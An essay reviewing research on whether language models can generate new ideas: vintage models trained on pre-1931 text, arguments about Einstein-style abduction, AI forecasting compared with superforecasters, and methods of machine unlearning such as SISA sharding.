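Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one of the largest. Talkie has 13 billion weights, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. To check that the cutoff had worked, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising each was to the model:

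surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Levine and colleagues also tested Talkie on Python, a programming language from decades after its cutoff. They showed it a few example programs and asked it to write new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts a model could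 also make that change by luck.

Levine and colleagues had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade Talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and after this process an earlier version of Talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did more to keep out modern influence in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. When they fine-tuned it to answer questions, they allowed only answers made of words from a passage from the period, plus common words such as "the".

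The independent researcher Michael Hla has come closest to running Hassabis's test. In a project called Machina Mirabilis, he trained a model on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to his model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he trained the base model on 22 billion tokens, trained it further on physics texts, and then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain.

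One of these is the photoelectric effect. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, but dim violet light may do so when bright red light cannot, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. In 1905, Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in separate packets, or quanta. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Hla's model once produced the answer that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea, but the model did not develop it further, and most of its attempts failed. More often, it imitated the language of old physics without capturing how the phenomena were related.

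Hla even gave the model the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model still didn't produce the theory, though an Einstein Test would probably exclude the thought experiment as too strong a hint.

### Weak models and leaky archives

These failures provide little evidence about language models in general, because vintage models are weak. The table uses results from Luo and colleagues. The science questions are multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren, and guessing would get about 25% right. For the last two columns, Luo and colleagues asked each model about historical events and counted an answer if it added correct information that wasn't in the question.

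| Model | Weights | Text up to | Science questions | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The largest version of GPT-2, a modern model from 2019 with only 1.55 billion weights, answered 50.8% of the science questions correctly. Nobody would expect GPT-2 to follow a derivation of general relativity, let alone invent one.

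Some of the weakness comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of the recent model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Much of the rest probably comes from the data. Old books have to go through text-recognition software, which makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that training on these transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

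Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of Talkie on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The two models were similar at basic language and number tasks, so most of Talkie's basic competence doesn't depend on training on modern text.

Leakage causes the opposite problem, because it could make a success meaningless. Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and give some information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to an error in library dates. Catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 had passed the date filter.

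The small percentages in the table's last column may understate such leaks. TypewriterLM could answer questions about only a fifth of the events its training data was supposed to cover. If it recalls leaked events equally often, about 3% of the later events (0.6%/0.203) were in its data. The true share could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, which makes them harder to recall. A physics idea could leak in the same way, and a few sentences in a misdated journal might be enough to give away the answer.

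Larger vintage models would be a better test. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the best models of 2026, and the amount of text from 1911 is fixed.

### Zahavy's argument about the missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models can't make the step that led to general relativity, even with all the knowledge Einstein had. He thinks size isn't the main obstacle. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference.

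Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but he thinks they lack abduction, at least of the kind that produces new scientific principles. Induction finds a rule from many cases, as when someone sees that the street is wet on rainy days and concludes that rain wets the street. Deduction applies a rule to a case, so if it is raining, the street will be wet. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. If the street is wet on a cloudless morning, perhaps someone has washed it.

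His first step is to show that Einstein couldn't have relied on induction. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which amounts to about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted, or roughly a twelve-millionth of a full circle on each trip round the Sun. Astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. A training procedure would have had almost nothing to correct. If e is the error of a prediction and the loss is e², then the slope that tells the procedure how to change a weight w is

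2e · ∂e/∂w

and this is close to zero whenever e is.

Some researchers believe discovery is a form of compression, the search for the shortest description of the data. Zahavy replies that general relativity looked simple only when it was finished. For years, work on the theory made the mathematics more complicated, and a system looking for short descriptions might have preferred to keep Newton's theory and add Vulcan, a hypothetical planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

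Zahavy argues that deduction could not have been enough either, because it needs premises to start from. He thinks, though, that a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the whole theory, and might do so faster than Einstein did. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity, and lost two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find such a mistake by systematically trying the derivation with different sets of assumptions.

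The premises therefore had to come from somewhere else. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor reaches both at once, so they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, as objects do under gravity on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are the same phenomenon within the box, which is known as the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached it by imagining physical sensations, which a system trained on text can't do. To address this, Zahavy proposes connecting AI systems to simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

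I find the first step more convincing than the last. Prediction error isn't the only signal that a theory needs work. Newton's gravity acted instantly across space, which conflicted with the newer theory of electromagnetism. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could find such contradictions in the literature. He is right that finding a contradiction is different from knowing how to resolve it, but he doesn't show that only physical imagination can resolve it. People have written a great deal about falling, lifts and the feeling of weight, and a model might be able to use those descriptions in place of the sensations.

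His account also complicates Hassabis's test. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a thorough archive from 1911 would already contain it. On Zahavy's view, a model trained on that archive could succeed largely by deduction, so its success wouldn't show that it could make the jump. A 1906 cutoff would test that better.

### Predicting moves without learning the board

Zahavy supports his case with the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, whose transformer predicted planets' positions accurately but produced a nonsensical law of gravity. They had tested for this kind of failure in other settings too, including the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position on the board, so a model that has learned to keep track of the board should treat those sequences alike. To find out, they fine-tuned models on many small invented tasks in which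 the right answer depended only on the board, then measured

R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

A model that gave the same answer to everything would get a perfect R of 1 but a D of 0, so both measures are necessary. The models did poorly. They tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, probably because they were originally trained only to predict a legal move, which often doesn't require knowing the whole board.

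The repair by Liu and colleagues shows how much can depend on a small hint. In Newton's physics, a planet's next position r follows from its last two and the acceleration a that gravity causes:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(r(t)) Δt²

This is why limiting their transformer to recent positions led it to represent forces instead of fitting ellipses. The restriction doesn't specify how strong gravity is at a given distance, so the network still had to learn that. But they knew in advance that Newton's law needs only recent positions. A researcher studying an unknown phenomenon would have to try several such restrictions to see which led to good predictions in new conditions.

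### What a check can add to an archive

A system trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to copy past examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a well-known early example, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, without data from human games.

For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability p(m) for every possible move m, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look several moves ahead, which gives a better set of move probabilities, π(m). The program chooses a move from these, plays the game to the end against itself, and records the result z. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, training then reduces

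(z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m)

The second term has the same form as a language model's loss, but its target comes from AlphaZero's own search instead of being the word a person wrote. As the network improves, the search improves too and provides better targets. After 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155 and lost 6, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018.

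A little arithmetic shows why checking helps with new ideas. Suppose a language model gives a correct but unusual answer a probability of one in a thousand. If it always prints its likeliest answer, nobody will ever see this one. If it makes 3,000 varied attempts and a computer checks each, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The developer can then train the model on the successful attempt to make it more likely to produce similar ideas, whereas an archive can only return ideas that someone has recorded.

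A model can produce a new idea only if it gives that idea some probability. If an argument needs ten unusual steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the model will produce the whole argument about once in ten billion attempts. If something can recognise each good step, the model can find them one at a time, in about 100 attempts at single steps. AlphaZero's estimate v of a game's outcome plays roughly this role in chess. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads anywhere useful, so the model has to judge usefulness itself.

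### A conjecture disproved in 2026

Mathematics is a good field for studying the effect of such checks because a computer can verify a proof step by step. Zahavy notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and that some have produced verified solutions to open research questions.

In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan, who also worked on the orbit experiment, called this a real conceptual advance. In his view, the system had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than simply trying every possibility. He added that, unlike Einstein's breakthrough, the disproof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote that month that AI systems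 were "still mostly rehashing techniques" from published work.

Nobody had disproved Erdős's conjecture before, so the system can't have copied the disproof from its training data. The disproof could be described as a rearrangement of known techniques, as Castelvecchi wrote of AI systems in general, but most human proofs also build on known techniques. A definition of rearrangement broad enough to cover this disproof would probably cover most of mathematics. The stronger claim, that models fitted to past records can't produce anything new, is false. The disproof doesn't refute Öhman's version, because he already distinguishes this kind of innovation from beginning.

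This success also fits the view that a model's success depends on what stays the same. A theorem that was true in 1911 is still true, and the rules of logic don't change after a model is trained. Mathematics therefore has no concept shift, which makes it an unusually favourable place to look for new ideas. In physics, a consistent theory can still be wrong about the world. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915, but the hypothetical planet Vulcan would also have explained it, had it existed. Astronomers needed new observations to tell which explanation was right, and a system with only old data could not have made them.

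### Solving problems and posing them

The AI system that disproved Erdős's conjecture was working on a problem that a person had posed. Zahavy thinks this is importantly different from what Einstein did, because a system proving a theorem has a definite goal, whereas Einstein had to decide that gravity needed a new theory when most physicists were satisfied with the old one. Hassabis has similarly asked whether a computer, which can play Go better than anyone, could have invented the game.

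The same division of labour appears in physics. Anthropic (2026) discusses a paper on particle collisions in which a model found a simple formula hidden in complicated expressions. The formula was useful, but the paper's main result was the underlying physics, which would have been interesting without it. Anthropic describes people identifying the problem and models simplifying and generalising, but leaves open how far this pattern extends beyond problems with so much algebraic structure.

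In other fields, finding suitable problems may take much of the effort. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) tried recent models on unsolved questions in history. He recommends problems that experts have already identified and whose sources are available digitally. He thinks it matters most that a proposed answer can be clearly shown to be right or wrong.

Still, solving a hard problem usually involves posing smaller ones. A mathematician may invent a definition, or guess that an intermediate statement is true and try to prove it. Mullainathan's comment about new abstractions suggests that AI systems now do some of this. They can also learn by making up variations of a difficult problem and solving them, a method Zahavy describes. He and his colleagues used it on a notoriously hard chess position named after the physicist Roger Penrose, and DeepMind used it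 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In those cases, the new problems can be judged by their use in solving the original one. An intermediate statement is worth posing if it helps with the proof, and a practice problem if it makes the system better at the real one. Without an original problem, it is much harder to say what makes a question good. Proof checkers can't distinguish deep theorems from dull ones, and an archive mainly shows which questions people have already found interesting.

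Hassabis calls this sense of what to work on "taste", and says it may be the hardest thing for machines to imitate. He expects AI systems will have to do their own experiments to develop it, much as students do. At the same IISc event, the institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, warned that training on many people's ratings tends to average out their judgements, which is unlikely to produce anything interesting. He suggested that a model might instead learn as the apprentice of one outstanding scientist. Mullainathan proposes grading theories on their simplicity and how much they explain, as well as on their predictions. His criteria would give a system some credit for an idea like Einstein's before anyone had tested it, though people would still have to decide how to weigh them.

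Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, could help test whether a model can produce ideas its data lacked. Researchers could ask a model trained on text up to 1911 which problems physicists should pursue, then compare its suggestions with the problems that later proved important. The comparison would be fairer if experts also judged the suggestions nobody pursued, since a good question may have gone unanswered only because no one tried to answer it.

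## Whether models can forecast breaks with the past

Vintage models are hard to test because later knowledge can leak into their archives. Forecasts avoid this problem because the answer doesn't exist yet when the system makes its prediction. If AI systems only repeat the past, they should forecast badly, and worst when a trend breaks. By 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on standard questions, but their record on trend breaks is much weaker.

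### Scoring an open question

Forecasters usually answer a yes-or-no question with a probability p. The Brier score compares it with the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − y)²

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. If an event's true chance is q, the expected score is

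q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest at p = q, so forecasters do best on average by giving their honest estimate.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) names two components of a good forecasting score, calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated by quoting the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but needs more information to tell one case from another.

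*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that nobody can yet answer, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Testing models on past events is quicker and easier to repeat, but *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* warns that this risks leaking the answers.

Most leading systems search the web before they answer, so their scores reflect current news as well as what the model learned in training. But Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that news made forecasts less accurate on some subjects, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

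### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are often about one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would still appear by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind,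 the figure was about 15%. The data therefore show no clear difference, but they don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally good. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest between bots and ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. If an event happens, the bot team's score is

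100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the bots' probability and h is the professionals'. If the bots say 60% and the professionals say 66%, the bots score −9.5.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

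Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, a gap that was far from statistically significant. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

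Bots and people also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, where a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, withdraws the view he held a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### The old baseline and the market price

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

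The old baseline also makes the comparison less direct, because the AI systems answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder. For market questions, ForecastBench allows for this by subtracting the score that the market price m would have received:

(p − y)² − (m − y)²

On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. For Cassi's system, the difference was −0.0220 on later questions. Comparing these two differences is fair only if markets were about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results don't seem to be public yet.

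ForecastBench also shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well forecasters would score if they simply submitted that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% every time gives 50. Copying the price would have given them 70.9.

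The superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But a price reflects other people's judgements about what has changed, so a system that relies on it can keep up with events without foreseeing any of them. The Metaculus bots couldn't copy the professionals' forecasts, though they could look for prices elsewhere.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions. As Good Judgment describes the results, the system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters kept their estimated probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI system's dropped below 90%.

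### Why good scores can hide missed breaks

On most contest questions, forecasters do better by expecting little to change. In Metaculus's spring contest, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved No, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. Metaculus even reminded its own bots in their prompt that "the world changes slowly most of the time". On ForecastBench, half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider them nearly settled.

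Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a trend will break, and two of the trends do. A forecaster who answers 2% every time gets an average Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent, but foresees neither break. Another forecaster, who gives 50% to the two real breaks and 2% to the rest, scores about 0.005. The second set of forecasts is much more useful, but the difference in scores would be hard to see among hundreds of ordinary questions.

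*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) looked at escalations of conflict in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, missed all five escalations among the 120 cases, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model using eleven numbers about recent events caught all five. Its reported accuracy implies that it also raised about 17 false alarms, but its results show that the data contained some warning.

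Sometimes the data contain no sign of a coming break. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) examines why forecasters missed the rise in inflation in 2021. In December 2020, even the latest figures came from the calm period, so tests for a break in past data couldn't detect one. Models that weighted all years equally had learned mostly from calm ones. The paper proposes giving more weight to earlier supply disruptions. This resembles the weather models' use of storms from other oceans, but someone has to decide which past events are relevant.

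### Fast growth that suddenly ends

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models directly on breaks with the past, using 50 simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. The models received 60 steps of the growth as unlabelled numbers and forecast a range of values up to 210 steps ahead.

More capable models tended to do worse. The correlation between the models' ranking on general capability and their ranking on accuracy was −0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. When growth before a similar fall was linear instead of exponential, the correlation was +0.61. The stronger models seem to have detected the exponential curve better and continued it further, especially in their highest estimates.

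The same thing happened with real measles outbreaks in the United States from 1928 to 1962. Merrill and colleagues used every season with adequate data, rather than picking seasons where they knew the models would fail. Stronger models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41). The pattern also appeared for Covid-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues chose those examples because they knew the trend had reversed.

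Telling the models which country's Covid-19 cases they were forecasting removed the problem, but identifying the hyperinflation data didn't help. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecast still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

A Brier score for a single yes-or-no question can miss this kind of error. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70% chance that cases will exceed 1,000, and there turn out to be 500. They get the same score, even if one thought 5,000 cases were plausible and the other 5 million. Merrill and colleagues therefore used a score that covers every possible threshold z:

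∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual number, F(z) is the forecast probability that the number will be at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The further a forecaster's high estimates are above the outcome, the larger the penalty. Stronger models did worse by this measure on long-range forecasts of a computer game, but better on yes-or-no questions about the same game.

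These results don't show how well a full forecasting system would perform. The models had no access to news, which might have mentioned the measures that ended an epidemic. In most of the tests, the researchers also kept step-by-step reasoning to a minimum, though in the game, the problem was worse among models that used it.

### Forecasting the effects of a choice

Decision makers often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives P(Y | X), the probability of Y in cases where X happens. This can differ a lot from a causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), which gives the probability of Y if someone makes X happen.

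Suppose there is an even chance that the economy will be weak before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. A recession follows with probability 60% after a weak economy and 20% after a strong one, whoever wins. Then the chance of a recession is 47% if the opposition wins and 30% if the government wins, although the result of the election has no effect on the economy. To get the causal answer, a forecaster has to average over the state of the economy, z, using its original probabilities:

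P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

This gives 40% for both parties. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) suggests that AI systems could do this with many more factors than people can manage. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations. But the answer would still be wrong if the forecaster left out a factor that mattered.

There is little evidence yet on how well AI systems do this. Alexander writes that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. According to *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the company FutureSearch offers causal forecasts only when there is a single decision maker, full information about the situation, and a decision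 that will come soon and be hard to reverse.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. Models are given a report on the game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. Unlike an election, a game can be replayed with one thing changed, so the researchers can also test causal forecasts. They copy the saved game, change something such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on. All nine models they focused on showed small average gains in two pilot tests of this kind, but Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations.

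The models' ordinary forecasts were less accurate at longer range. The average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. In a companion analysis of forecasts of how much money each civilisation would have, about half the outcomes at the longest range fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, when only about 10% should have. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, though, and its civilisations follow fixed rules.

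### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress has itself been hard to forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with what happened. In August 2025, Todd estimated that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by then, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

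The largest miss was on the Millennium Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, though formally validating the result could take several years.

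If the solution is correct, the Brier score for that 5% forecast is 0.9025, close to the worst possible. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. The misses are more worrying together, because most were in the same direction. But they aren't independent, because a single unexpected acceleration could have caused many of them.

Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something in between. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar problem. In January, she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI models would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, the estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, though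 with a very wide margin of error, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

In the epidemic tests, models continued a recent trend for too long, whereas forecasters of AI gave a recent trend too little weight. The earlier numbers alone were not enough to predict which error would occur.

Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, described much quicker progress than most forecasters expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to extrapolating from test results to real work. He calculates that such estimates overstate the length of tasks that AI can reliably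 do by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated AI's performance on tests, while some overestimated its use in practice.

Among the groups Todd compared, leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Things they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. They had commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, but they could also see results from unreleased models, which forecasters using public information couldn't.

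## Removing what a model has learned

Many of the failures described so far came from gaps in a model's data. People may also want a model to lose something its data contained, such as a patient's record, a pirated novel or laboratory knowledge with dangerous uses. For some simple models, engineers can remove the influence of chosen data exactly, or with a proven limit on what remains, so these models don't have to carry all of their past forward. For large language models, most methods only make the knowledge harder to reach, and a little further training often brings it back.

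### From search results to trained models

In 2014, Mario Costeja González won a case against Google Spain, which had listed outdated information about his financial difficulties in its search results. That October, Google removed more than 170,000 links to comply with the ruling, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) recounts how the case helped to establish a "right to be forgotten". Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation now includes this as a right to erasure.

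A search engine can comply by deleting an entry from its index, but a neural network has no such entries. Each training example slightly changes many weights, and other examples change the same weights, so no weight corresponds to one person's record. Whether Article 17 applies to trained models at all is still disputed, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Enforcement has settled little so far. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the company later won a court challenge, according to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

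The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They wanted to improve security as well as privacy. If an attacker slips false examples into the training data of an intrusion detector, its operators have to remove the effect of those examples before the detector is safe to use again.

One removal method works for learning procedures that use the data only through a small number of sums. Suppose a spam filter records that 300 of 1,000 spam messages contained the word "prize". If a user withdraws one of those 300 messages, the developer subtracts one from each total. The filter now stores 299 of 999, exactly what it would store if the message had never been in the data. A neural network keeps no such totals. Each training step starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced, so an early example affects every later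 step.

### What counts as unlearning

Write D for the training data and A for the training procedure. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence should go, and the retain set R is the rest. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model and the forget set, and produces a new model. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), F) ~ A(R)

where ~ means "has the same probability distribution as". Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. There is therefore no single correct model for U to match. It has to produce each possible model as often as training without F would have done.

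An approximate version allows a small difference. For every set S of possible models,

P(U(A(D), F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(R) ∈ S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, then no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier than it would be after retraining.

Nobody can confirm exact unlearning from the finished weights alone. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of points that lie perfectly on a line. Removing one point doesn't change the best-fit line, so nobody can tell from the line whether the point was removed. An auditor would have to check how the developer produced the model.

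The definition also compares the new model with a retrained one, which may still learn the same fact from the remaining data. If a developer removes one of a thousand articles that call Francis the Pope, a model retrained on the other 999 will still identify him as the Pope, and so should the unlearned model. Liu makes a similar point about Joe Biden's presidency, which was mentioned in news, books and casual messages that nobody could list in full. Unlearning in this sense is therefore poorly suited to removing an outdated fact that many documents repeat.

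Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for this definition. Many papers on language models use it to mean training a model to refuse certain questions or give confused or different answers. Those may be worthwhile aims, but a model can refuse a question without having forgotten anything.

### Splitting the data before training

Retraining without the forget set always meets the definition, but it requires a full training run. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that needs less computation, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. If someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With ten equal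 shards, that is a tenth of the data.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If K people withdraw records at random and there are S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

| Deletions in one batch | Share retrained with 10 shards | Share retrained with 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

When the training data is split into ten shards, handling twenty deletions together takes nearly as much computation as retraining from scratch. Handling them one at a time would take more, because twenty retrainings on a tenth of the data add up to two full ones.

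Slicing reduces retraining time further. Within each shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each addition. After a deletion, training can restart from the weights saved just before the slice containing the deleted record was added. For a single deletion, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple task with shopping records, and 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both tasks. The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Handling 39 deletions was 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by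 19.45 percentage points because each model had seen too few examples of each category.

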